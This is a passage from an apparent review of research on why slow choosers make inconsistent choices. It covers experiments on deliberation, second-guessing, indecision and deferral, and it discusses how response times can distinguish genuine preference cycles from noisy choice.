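In the first of Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's five experiments, 32 students rated how attractive they found Chinese characters. About 50 minutes later they rated eight of the same characters again, mixed with new ones. The researchers told half the students to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and the other half to go with their first impression. They measured inconsistency as the average gap between a student's two ratings of the same character. The largest possible gap was 50.

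The next three experiments used the same method with other items:

| Items | People | Time per item at first rating: first impression / deliberation | Average gap: first impression | Average gap: deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 2.4 / 4.6 seconds | 5.83 | 7.85 |
| Paintings | 73 | 2.3 / 3.9 seconds | 3.09 | 3.82 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 5.7 / 8.2 seconds | 3.19 | 4.72 |
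| Flats with nine features | 90 | 2.8 / 3.5 seconds (all flats) | 5.18 | 6.60 |
| Flats with three features | Same 90 | As above | 4.91 | 4.54 |

The jellybean experiment had a third group, who received no advice on how to decide. Their average gap was 3.44, close to that of the people who followed their first impression. So the difference seems to come from deliberation making people less consistent, rather than from first impressions making them more consistent. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results.

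Deliberation did no harm when the flats had only three features, as we would expect if the problem is unstable weights, but the difference between simple and complex flats was not quite significant (p = 0.06). In the fifth experiment, all 93 students deliberated about Chinese characters. The average gap was 5.61 for those who considered only symmetry, 6.83 for those who received the usual instructions, and 7.25 for those who considered five features. The three groups took about equally long, so the gap depended on how many features people considered rather than how long they thought.

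Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also cite a 1996 experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone that looked directly at how much weight people gave to features such as the shape of the nose when rating faces. People who thought about their reasons before rating the faces weighted the features less consistently.

The p-values reported for the main comparisons, which are 0.05, 0.05, 0.028, 0.04 and 0.03, give good reason to be careful with these results. If deliberation had no effect, significant p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and a real effect would make values near zero more common. The chance that five significant results would all be above 0.025 is therefore at most 1 in 32. This pattern can arise when researchers have some freedom over when to stop collecting data or which analyses to report, but it can also be bad luck.

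The experiments also measured ratings rather than choices. Someone who rates coffee jellybeans 10 and later 15, and lemon ones 0 both times, has changed a rating but would choose coffee both times. People who use more of the scale will tend to have larger gaps between their first and second ratings, even if their opinions are no less stable.

Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, report further failures to replicate a related effect claimed by Dijksterhuis and others, that people make better complex decisions after distraction than after careful thought. Their experiments tested how good people's decisions were, so they do not directly contradict the finding about consistency.

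If the finding is right, it may apply only weakly to gift cards, because each prize had only two parts and was therefore simpler than the flats on which deliberation did no harm. Someone second-guessing themselves could still complicate the choice by thinking about how often they would use each card, who they might go with, and whether they should be saving money on groceries.

### Relying on feelings

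*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people chose between every pair of eight or ten electronic gadgets. The researchers tried to make some people rely more on their emotional reactions, for example by showing pictures instead of names, and counted the choice cycles.

| Comparison (less emotional / more emotional) | People | Average number of cycles | Cycles expected from random choice | Total time choosing |
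|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names / pictures, online | 534 | 4.6 / 2.7 | 30 | 199 / 142 seconds |
| Names / pictures, in a laboratory | 75, including a third group | 1.4 / 0.4 | 14 | No significant difference |
| Black-and-white / colour pictures | 88 | 2.2 / 1.1 | 30 | 120 / 110 seconds (p = 0.10) |
| Low / high trust in feelings, names only | 202, including those shown pictures | 6.3 / 3.7 | 30 | No significant difference |
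| Remembering 3 digits / 10 digits | 40 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 14 | 85 / 85 seconds |

To change how much people trusted their feelings, the researchers asked them to describe either two or ten times when trusting their feelings had worked out well. Thinking of ten is hard, which may lead people to conclude that their feelings are rarely a good guide.

Counting cycles can exaggerate the effect of one odd choice, but Lee and colleagues report that their results also hold with other measures. One is the smallest number of choices that would have to change to remove every cycle, which equals the Houtman-Maks score when each choice is between two options.

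Pictures might simply have helped people remember the gadgets. To check this, the second experiment included a group who saw both names and pictures. They averaged 1.2 cycles, about as many as the people who saw only names, even though they had all the information in the pictures. This counts against the memory explanation, but groups of about 25 people are too small to rule it out.

The digits experiment is harder to accept. Lee and colleagues argue that remembering ten digits leaves people less able to reason, so they rely on feelings and choose more consistently. Drichoutis and Nayga found no effect of a similar memory task in a much larger sample. People remembering digits might instead become more consistent by adopting a simple rule, such as always picking the gadget they would use most. Lee and colleagues reply that simple rules are known to cause cycles. Some do, but a rule that always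 ranks options on the same feature cannot.

These experiments give only limited support to the idea that second-guessing makes people who decide slowly inconsistent. Trust in feelings and the number of digits changed how many cycles people made, but not how long they took. Only the comparisons between names and pictures showed clear differences in both, and people who see only a name have to recall what the gadget does. That makes the choice harder, which would slow people down and cause mistakes even if they never doubted an answer.

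Across all five experiments, longer decision times were associated with a slightly higher chance of a cycle. The effect was small, and it did not explain why people were more consistent about gadgets that others rated as more exciting than useful.

### Changing one's mind without being prompted

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, observed second thoughts as they happened. People had 20 seconds to pick the cheapest of several petrol offers, each with a different price and quantity, and could change their answer as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random and paid them according to the answer they had selected at that moment. This gave them a reason to enter a rough answer quickly and improve it later.

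The researchers were studying the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. Someone makes a choice reversal if they choose offer B over offer A, but switch to A when a worse version of A is added.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the offer that had a worse version beside it gained a lead of about 25 percentage points in the first few seconds. The lead had almost disappeared by the end, mostly because people changed their minds. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. People who decided more slowly were also less affected from the start.

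In this study, second thoughts made people more consistent, but many of these changes were probably not second-guessing. The payment rule encouraged people to answer before they had finished comparing the offers, so a later change could just be the end of the first comparison, which is closer to caution than to second-guessing. The task also had a right answer that people could move towards. When two offers cost the same per litre, the attraction effect persisted. A choice between two gift-card prizes that someone likes about equally is more like the choice between those two offers.

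More time does not always make choices more consistent. Gaudeul and Crosetto describe two earlier studies in which the attraction effect grew as researchers raised the time limit, from one second to five in one study and from two seconds to eight in the other. People may need a few seconds to notice that one option is clearly worse than another, and longer to realise that the worse option should not affect their choice.

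Forcing people to wait before choosing would be a better test, because it gives them time without telling them how to use it. Gaudeul and Crosetto wrote in 2023 that nobody had tried this with the attraction effect or similar effects. In other research, waiting periods led people to make more patient choices and choose healthier food, but someone can be more patient on average without being more consistent.

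### Showing people their inconsistencies

Revision experiments ask people to reconsider choices they have already made. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they would let certain rules choose for them. The transitivity rule, for instance, picks gamble A over C for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C. About 85 percent accepted each rule, while about 10 percent accepted the opposite rules.

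The same people then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed each person every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
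|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same gamble when a third is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Choose the same gamble when the pair is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

The first and third rules forbid choice reversals, and people repaired nearly four in five of these when they saw them.

Some repairs would happen by luck, because the researchers asked people to reconsider only choices that conflicted. If someone who had given two different answers to the same pair answered both again by tossing a coin, the answers would match half the time, and a quarter of the time both would change and still conflict. Luck would therefore produce two repairs for every failed change. For repeated pairs, Nielsen and Rehbeck found about ten repairs for every change that wasn't a repair, so most people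 seem to have repaired the conflict on purpose. The transitivity result is less convincing, because six of the seven other ways to choose from three pairs are transitive, so a random change would usually be a repair.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, focused on the rule about removing a third gamble. They conclude that people see violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but find no evidence that people see violations of the other four rules, including the one about repeated pairs, that way. The 79 percent in the table may therefore partly reflect a general willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck included opposite rules to detect this, but people broke the opposite of the repeated-pairs rule only seven times, too few for a good comparison.

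In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball found a similar move towards consistency when 596 Cornell students reconsidered their choices about hypothetical retirement investments. After seeing which of their choices conflicted, the students followed all but one of the rules of expected utility theory more closely. But Herweg and colleagues found that people do not always want to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which few people changed their choices after hearing why those choices broke a rule.

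### Why being shown a conflict differs from doubting

Someone who sees two conflicting choices side by side can judge both with the same reasons in mind, but a second-guesser usually reconsiders one menu at a time and may have forgotten what they chose earlier. A person who picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time will give conflicting answers 48 percent of the time when they see the pair twice. If they rethink each answer separately and are no more accurate than before, that figure is unchanged. If they see both answers together and pick one for both occasions, it falls to zero.

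The revision experiments therefore show that people can remove inconsistencies once they know about them, but not that private doubts have the same effect.

Experiments that let people revise their choices without pointing out a conflict come closer to ordinary second thoughts. Breig and Feldman (2024) did this in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, showing people their earlier decisions about risk and letting them revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck compared an earlier version of that study with several others and conclude that people often became more consistent whichever method the researchers used. However, revising did not improve people's scores in Nitsch and colleagues' research. Simple repetition did help in Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment, the opposite of what we would expect if most people were replacing good answers with worse ones.

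In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, participants who knew their gambles conflicted with a rule seemed to hesitate less if they changed the gambles than if they dropped the rule. Those who changed their gambles first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". That person, at least, already had doubts when making the original choices, and revising them resolved those doubts.

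### Whether habitual doubters are the slow, inconsistent people

Second-guessing can explain why some people are both slow and inconsistent only if it is a fairly stable habit. Psychologists have questionnaires for related traits. Indecisiveness scales measure how hard people find it to make decisions and stick to them, and maximizing scales measure their tendency to keep looking for the best option instead of accepting one that is good enough. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give people such a questionnaire and also measure their response times and reversals.

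None of the experiments on deliberation, feelings or petrol offers did this. Gaudeul and Crosetto came closest, with a questionnaire about how easily shoppers get confused, but the answers made no difference to their results. They also cite a 2012 study by Mao and Oppewal in which people who said they relied more on intuition showed a larger attraction effect. If habitual doubters rely less on intuition than others, this suggests they would be more consistent in that kind of choice.

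People prone to second-guessing and people prone to indecision would probably both agree that they find decisions hard. A questionnaire item about how often they change their mind after deciding would better separate the two groups.

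## Indecision: choosing without a preference or a rule

Unlike second-guessers, indecisive people never reach an answer, but most experiments make them choose from every menu anyway. In 1957 the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa warned that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) quotes this remark and tests whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose.

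Aumann gave the idea a formal basis in 1962 with a version of utility theory that doesn't require people to be able to rank every pair of options. The option a person prefers always has the higher utility, but one option can also have higher utility than another when the person can't rank the two. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) explains that choices reveal preferences directly only if people can rank every pair of options. If they can't, choosing x over y may mean only that they had to choose something.

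### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone has two job offers, one from a charity whose work they believe in and one from a bank that pays twice as much. They have no preference between the two. The bank then adds £1,000 to its offer. They prefer the raised offer to the original one, but do they now prefer the bank to the charity?

If they were indifferent between the charity and the original bank job, they should prefer the raised offer, because it is better than a job they considered exactly as good as the charity. But if they could not weigh meaningful work against money, another £1,000 is unlikely to help them decide.

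Suppose both kinds of people toss a coin when they have no preference but must choose:

| Pair | Indifferent person | Person with incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Raised bank offer or original bank offer | Always the raised offer | Always the raised offer |
| Original bank offer or charity | Each half the time | Each half the time |
| Charity or raised bank offer | Always the raised offer | Each half the time |
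| Chance of a choice cycle | 0% | 25% |

The person with incomplete preferences produces a cycle when they choose the raised offer over the original, the original over the charity, and the charity over the raised offer. This happens a quarter of the time, as often as if they tossed a coin for all three pairs, even though they have a firm preference on one pair.

A long response time cannot replace this test, because both people have zero drift and would be equally slow to choose between the charity and the original bank offer.

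The test is harder to use when choices are noisy. Suppose the extra £1,000 gives the indifferent person a drift of only 0.05 towards the bank, with the threshold and noise both set to 1. They would then choose the raised offer over the charity 52.5 percent of the time. An experimenter would need about 3,000 repetitions to have a good chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss.

Larger raises would make it easier to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the jobs. If a raise gives the indifferent person a drift of 1, they choose the bank 88 percent of the time, and their mean decision time falls from 1.00 to 0.76. Someone who still cannot rank the jobs chooses the bank 50 percent of the time, and their mean decision time stays at 1.00. A big enough raise would presumably persuade almost anyone to choose the bank, so the best sign of incomplete preferences is a wide range of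 raises that change neither the choices nor the decision times.

Another approach is to let people name every option they would accept. When the bank has made only its original offer, both people would accept either job. When the raised bank offer is added, the indifferent person would accept only that offer, while the undecided person would accept either it or the charity job. Gerasimou credits this approach to Eliaz and Ok (2006), who infer indecision when someone accepts both of two options from one menu but only one of them from another menu that includes both. The Houtman-Maks score counts this pattern as a mistake, so someone with stable but incomplete preferences can look inconsistent without ever choosing at random.

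The approach cannot always distinguish indifference from indecision. Someone who always accepts or rejects two options together may be indifferent between them, but Gerasimou points out that a person who cannot rank them could make the same choices.

### How often choosing without a preference produces cycles

Tossing a coin is only one way to choose without a preference. Rubinstein and Segal work out how often other random procedures produce cycles.

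In a procedure that Block and Marschak described in 1960, a person has several rankings in mind and draws one at random for each comparison. Suppose our job-seeker is choosing between a bank, a charity and a council, and thinks of only one consideration at a time:

- Pay: bank, charity, council
- Meaning: charity, council, bank
- Commute: council, bank, charity

If each consideration is equally likely to come to mind, they choose the bank over the charity, the charity over the council, and the council over the bank, each two times in three. The chance of a cycle is then 8/27 + 1/27, or one in three. This is the most the procedure can produce, and it is higher than the one in four produced by coin tossing.

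Memory can make cycles much rarer. Suppose someone compares a with b, then b with c, then c with a. They remember their impression of b for the second comparison and of c for the third, but form a new impression of a when it comes up again. Rubinstein and Segal show that the chance of a cycle is then at most one in four. If the impressions of all three options vary over the same range, the chance is one in twelve.

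A person with a stable ranking who makes the wrong choice about 9 percent of the time would produce just as many cycles. With only three options, then, someone with no preference could be mistaken for someone who occasionally errs. Showing each person the same pair twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first impressions, would distinguish the two. The person with no preference would reverse half of their choices, compared with about 17 percent for the person with the stable ranking.

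Some people may have preferences that are both incomplete and cyclical. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choices under uncertainty that show these two departures from the standard theory together. Most existing models allow only one at a time.

### Whether more thought would settle the choice

The economist Amartya Sen (1997) divided incomplete preferences into two kinds. They are tentative if the person lacks information and might form a preference after learning or thinking more, as when someone doesn't know what the charity job involves. They are assertive if they come from a conflict of values that the person cannot resolve, as when someone knows both jobs well and still sees no way to weigh money against meaning.

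The two should look different when people face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that each time an undecided person sees the two jobs, they have a 30 percent chance of forming a lasting preference, which is equally likely to favour either job. Until then, they choose at random and take 1 unit of time. Afterwards, they always choose the job they prefer and take half as long.

They reverse their previous choice only if they were still undecided after making it and now choose the other job. After n showings, the chance that they reverse at the next one is therefore ½ × 0.7ⁿ.

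| Showing | Tentative: mean time | Tentative: chance of reversing the previous choice | Assertive: mean time | Assertive: chance of reversing the previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.85 | 35% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 17% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 12% | 1.00 | 50% |

But people with an assertive gap may not keep tossing coins. They might get tired of the question and adopt a rule, such as repeating their last answer, which would also make them fast and consistent without giving them a preference. A small raise for the job they keep turning down could reveal that they lack a preference if they apply the rule loosely, but not if they apply it mechanically.

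### Comparing forced choice with the option to defer

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested the forced-choice argument with five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. For instance, one was wireless but from a little-known brand. Participants in St Andrews saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose a headset from every menu, while others could select "I'm not choosing now".

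At the end, each participant chose again from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they picked. In the first experiment, winners started with £7 and lost £4 if they changed an earlier choice or £1 if they had deferred. In the second, these amounts were £8, £6 and 50p.

| Both experiments combined | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 128 | 154 |
| No reversals or cycles | 57% | 71% |
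| Average Houtman-Maks score | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The differences are statistically significant in the combined data but not in either experiment alone. Everyone who produced a longer cycle also directly reversed a choice between two headsets.

Deferring also leaves fewer choices that could conflict. To allow for this, the researchers simulated random choices from only the menus where each person had chosen something. About 10 percent of the simulated people in the deferral group were perfectly consistent, and almost none in the other group. Subtracting these shares from the actual ones leaves 61 percent in the deferral group and 57 percent in the other, so most of the gap disappears.

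That correction is probably too large. Someone who deferred on nearly every menu was almost certain to be consistent, yet the correction in effect counts them as inconsistent. If the automatic passes came from about 15 such people, leaving them out would give 68 percent against 57 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance.

A bigger worry is that some of the deferrals on larger menus may have had little to do with indecision, since many people also deferred when there was nothing to decide. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where deferring cost money and achieved nothing. Yet 58 people in the deferral group, about two in five of those who had passed the comprehension quiz, deferred on at least one of these menus. The researchers excluded them, and report that the main results are stronger with them included.

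The best evidence for the indecision explanation comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in at the end. It had 22 statements, such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". The researchers compared the most decisive third of people with the most indecisive third:

| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive people with no reversals or cycles | 70% | 72% |
| Indecisive people with no reversals or cycles | 47% | 78% |
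| Average Houtman-Maks score, decisive people | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Average Houtman-Maks score, indecisive people | 1.10 | 0.53 |

The option to defer made no significant difference to decisive people, but it closed the gap between them and indecisive people. Making fewer choices can explain only part of this. On average, people deferred on about one menu in six. Skipping menus at random at that rate would cut a score of 1.10 to roughly 0.9, and skipping twice as many would cut it to about 0.7.

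People who second-guess their choices would probably also score as indecisive, but being able to defer should not have stopped them from reversing the choices they did make. Some people may also have rated themselves as indecisive because they had just struggled to choose between the headsets.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether stable but incomplete preferences could explain the deferrals. One person, for example, chose headset A over two others and headset B over the same two, but deferred when A and B were both on the menu. For 81 percent of those who deferred, a model in which people choose only when one option beats all the others fitted better than a complete ranking. This is not very surprising, because a complete ranking treats every deferral as an error. The incomplete-preference model fitted 30 percent of them perfectly, which is more impressive, although it would also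 perfectly fit anyone who deferred on every menu.

Two results suggest that much of the indecision was assertive rather than tentative. First, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second, yet they deferred about as often in both, even though only those in the first could expect to learn something by deferring. Deferring cost less in the second experiment, however, which may have offset this difference. Second, people deferred as often late in the session as early on. The same was true in Dohmen and Gerasimou's repeated lottery experiment.

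The people who had to choose seemed to settle some of their doubts. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each menu, or roughly 70 percent over the session. Those who could defer did not improve significantly. When the researchers ignored everyone's first five choices, the gap between the groups shrank from 14 percentage points to 8. Having to choose may therefore cause reversals at first but also help people work out what they want.

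The finding may not extend to other kinds of options. Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment, with pairs of lotteries, and found no overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

### Whether deferral reveals indecision

The economist Thomas Schelling reportedly went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide, and went home with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one on sale. Tversky and Shafir (1992) argue in *Choice under Conflict* that people are more likely to put off a decision when it involves more conflict, and report that adding or improving options can have this effect. Someone who simply picks the most valuable option would never put off a decision because an option was added or improved.

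Later evidence is much less favourable. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson report 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, which cast doubt on whether creating conflict reliably makes people defer. This weakens the case for treating deferral as a measure of indecision, but it does not show that people who defer have complete preferences.

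Time pressure may also affect deferral. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which people in a hurry deferred less when the choice involved a lot of conflict, but not when it involved little. It proposes that they relied more on rules that avoid trade-offs, such as taking the cheapest option that meets a minimum standard.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) combined the small-improvement test with an option to defer the choice. People could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of money, or wait a week and then choose between them. Committing came with slightly larger prizes, so an indifferent person should commit rather than wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

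But people may also pay to wait because they expect their circumstances or tastes to change. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment on sharing personal data. When waiting was free, 22 percent of people chose to decide later, and 14 percent still did when it cost $1. When deciding immediately cost $1 instead, 61 percent waited. The paper interprets this as a preference for flexibility, which people can have even if they know what they would choose today.

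### Choosing at random on purpose

Some people may deliberately give different answers to the same question. In experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), people who faced the same decision several times often chose differently, and many were willing to pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. These people might prefer a mixture of the options to any single one, perhaps to avoid regret or to spread their risk.

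In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate this wish from incomplete preferences. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the experiment, people chose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the same two sums with unknown odds. They could also leave the choice to a random device. Someone who is indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery when its odds improve, so indifference can explain only one use of the device. Half of the participants used it more than once.

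In a follow-up, about half of those who repeatedly used the device were never willing to pay for it, while about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that the first group's behaviour fits incomplete preferences and the second group's fits a preference for randomizing. Paying therefore means almost the opposite of what it means in the deferral experiments, where people pay to keep the choice rather than to give it away, and researchers take paying as a sign of indecision.

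People who randomize deliberately need not be slow. Someone who knows they want a mixture can quickly pick one option this time and the other next time. Such people would weaken the link between slowness and inconsistency, so they are unlikely to explain it.

### Asking people whether they are sure

A more direct approach is to ask people how sure they are. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) offered people a choice between a lottery and each of a series of rising cash amounts. At each amount, participants could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. They then gave a best estimate of the amount at which they would switch to the cash. Only this estimate affected their pay, so they had no financial reason to report accurately the range over which they were unsure. Studies of this kind disagree on whether this uncertainty contributes much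 to preference reversals.

People can also feel unsure when they do have a preference. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* models people who each put a definite weight on another person's money but can discover that weight only through introspection and imperfect memory. Their preferences are complete, but they perceive them inaccurately.

In the paper's experiment, 300 people chose between money for themselves and money for someone else, and also judged which of two numbers was larger. Their response times and reported confidence were more closely related to their behaviour in the number task than in the money choices. Both may therefore be weaker guides to behaviour in matters of taste than in questions with a right answer.

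Psychologists who study attitudes call it ambivalence when someone has positive and negative views of the same thing in mind at once. *Holistic Decision-Making in Stopping Problems* (2026) notes that ambivalence is not always unpleasant, but when it is, people may avoid the decision, procrastinate or try to resolve the conflict. Feeling torn does not necessarily make people slower. Procrastinating and trying to resolve the conflict would, but avoiding the decision could make them faster, for example if they pick anything to get it over with.

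*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that people should be able to report conflict and indifference separately. Otherwise an analyst gives an answer made under conflict as much weight as a considered judgement. Separate reports could also show whether the slow choices that people later reverse are mainly those they felt torn about.

### Whether indecision explains why slower people are less consistent

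In *The dynamics of deferred decision*, Bhatia and Mullett (2016) measured how long people take over choices they would rather not make. They showed 58 people 100 pairs of popular films twice. In one round, participants had to choose. In the other, they could defer without penalty if they could not decide, and they did so 23 percent of the time.

When people had to choose, they took an average of 2.58 seconds on pairs where they deferred in the other round and 1.87 seconds on the rest. The difference remained after accounting for each person's general speed. They took 1.73 seconds to defer when they could, so they seem to have given up before they would have reached an answer.

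Bhatia and Mullett explain this with a time limit. Evidence builds up as in the drift-diffusion model, and a person defers if it has not reached a threshold before their patience runs out. This explains the slow choices without assuming incomplete preferences, because weak preferences also make people slow. People also deferred more when they had rated both films poorly, so some may have understood the choice well and disliked both options.

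The film experiment supports a link between indecision and slowness for individual choices. But indecision can explain why slower people are less consistent only if some people are more indecisive than others. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment allows a partial test, because one group had to choose from every menu and the other could defer for 30p. If indecision were the main cause, the link between slowness and inconsistency should be weaker in the group that could defer, since indecisive people could skip the menus they found difficult.

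With the more lenient consistency score, the correlation between response time and inconsistency was no weaker among people who could defer (0.45) than among those who had to choose (0.35). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, but there is no sign that deferral removed the cause of the link.

The group that could defer also did not make its remaining choices significantly faster. This is weaker evidence, because people deferred only 7.4 percent of the time. If the skipped menus would have taken 38 percent longer than the others, as in the film experiment, skipping them would have cut the average time by less than 3 percent, or about a fifth of a second per menu.

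The low rate of deferral also does not rule out indecision as an explanation. Almost half of the group never deferred, and some of them may have preferred an arbitrary choice to losing 30p. Their indecision would still have made them slow and inconsistent, as it would have under forced choice.

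## Using response times to tell real preference cycles from noise

People without a clear preference can produce choice cycles because their answers are partly random. Someone who never hesitates can also produce a cycle. A commuter might quickly pick the train over the bus, the bus over the car and the car over the train, and do the same every week. That person would be inconsistent without ever reversing a choice.

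Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about how many of the preference cycles they observe are real and how many are noise. Standard theories of choice can explain cycles that come from noise around a transitive ranking by allowing for errors, but they are wrong about anyone whose preferences really are cyclic.

### Why choice shares do not settle the dispute

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to separate real preference cycles from noise by asking people the same questions many times. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, each participant chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted a participant as preferring x to y if they chose x most of the time. By this definition, someone who usually chooses x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least half the time, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity.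 Almost all of the participants, whom Tversky had selected in advance, violated this condition at least once.

But majorities can form a cycle even if every single choice follows a transitive ranking. The job-seeker, for example, is equally likely to rank the jobs by pay (bank, charity, council), meaning (charity, council, bank) or commute (council, bank, charity). They therefore choose the bank over the charity, the charity over the council and the council over the bank, each two times in three.

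Suppose a second person really has that cyclic preference but picks the wrong job one time in three. Their shares would be the same as the first person's. Asking more often would measure the shares more precisely but would not tell the two people apart.

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a stricter test. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". So if a person switches between rankings but always follows the current one, the three choice shares cannot add up to more than 2. The job-seeker's shares add up to exactly 2, so they pass. When the researchers applied this test to Tversky's data and many later studies, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They conclude that people's preferences are generally transitive.

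This test can also mislead, because it assumes that people never make errors. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an adviser who chooses meeting place A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and C over A 30 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings could produce these shares, because they add up to 210 percent and the maximum is 200. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that a person with one fixed ranking would produce the same shares by erring 10 percent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 percent on the third.

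The test can also miss real cycles. Suppose a person's preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and a transitive ranking the rest of the time. Birnbaum points out that the shares then satisfy both conditions, even though the preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

### What response times add

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers, even if nothing is known about the shape of the noise. They assume that each time a person sees a pair of options, the person's preference between them is their average preference plus noise that averages zero. The person chooses the option they favour at that moment, and chooses faster when the preference is stronger. The option they prefer is the one they favour on average.

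Let p(x,y) be the share of showings on which the person chooses x over y, and F(x,y)(t) the share of those x choices made by time t. The theorem says that the person prefers x, or at least does not prefer y, if at every time t:

p(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F(y,x)(t)

In other words, by any given moment, x must have been chosen at least as often as y. If x has also been chosen more often than y by some moment, the preference for x is strict.

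Suppose a person sees a pair 100 times and chooses x on 70 of them. The table counts the choices made by each deadline in two cases:

| Deadline | x choices so far | y choices so far, if y is slow | y choices so far, if y is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 seconds | 55 | 20 | 28 |
| 4 seconds | 70 | 30 | 30 |

When the y choices are slow, x leads at every deadline and the condition holds. When the y choices are fast, the condition fails at 1 second, where the left side is 0.7 × 10/70 = 0.10 and the right side is 0.3 × 15/30 = 0.15.

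The failure matters because we know that faster choices are stronger, but not by how much. Suppose choices made in the first, second, third and fourth second have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. When the y choices are fast, the average strength is 0.72 in favour of x. If choices made in the first second have a strength of 20 instead, the average is 0.08 in favour of y. Both scales fit the data, so we cannot tell which option the person prefers, even though they chose x 70 percent of the time.

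With slow y choices, no such scale exists. The person chose x more often than y in every second, by 8, 17, 10 and 5 choices, so x comes out ahead whatever strengths we assign. In general, x only has to lead in the running totals, not within every second, because earlier choices reflect stronger preferences and an early lead therefore outweighs an equal deficit later.

The condition is easier to meet when choices are more one-sided. If the person almost always chooses x, the condition fails only if the few y choices are very fast. If the person chooses each option half the time, x choices must be at least as fast as y choices across the whole distribution of response times.

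The condition also fits the drift-diffusion model. With a constant threshold, the better option is chosen more often than the worse one, by the same ratio at every response time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option is still chosen more often if the threshold falls over time. With enough data, the condition would therefore correctly identify the preferred option whenever the model is true.

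### How the test applies to cycles

The original theorem assumes that each option has a value and that the strength of a preference between two options is the difference between their values, which rules out cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, drop this assumption and give each pair of options its own strength of preference. A person could then favour x over y by 1, y over z by 1, and z over x by 1. The proof still works because it deals with one pair at a time.

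If the test reveals preferences for x over y, y over z and z over x, then under the theorem's assumptions neither a transitive ranking nor a mixture of such rankings can explain them. In any ranking based on values, the three differences in value around the loop add up to zero. Their averages also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

Suppose the first job in each of the job-seeker's rankings is worth 2, the second 1 and the third 0. The job-seeker prefers the bank to the charity by 1 when thinking about pay or the commute, but prefers the charity by 2 when thinking about meaning. The job-seeker therefore chooses the charity less often than the bank, but faster, because the preference for it is stronger. The condition fails for this pair, and it fails for the other two pairs in the same way.

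A failed test does not show that a cycle came from noise. It only means that the data fit both explanations.

### A simple rule that produces fast cycles

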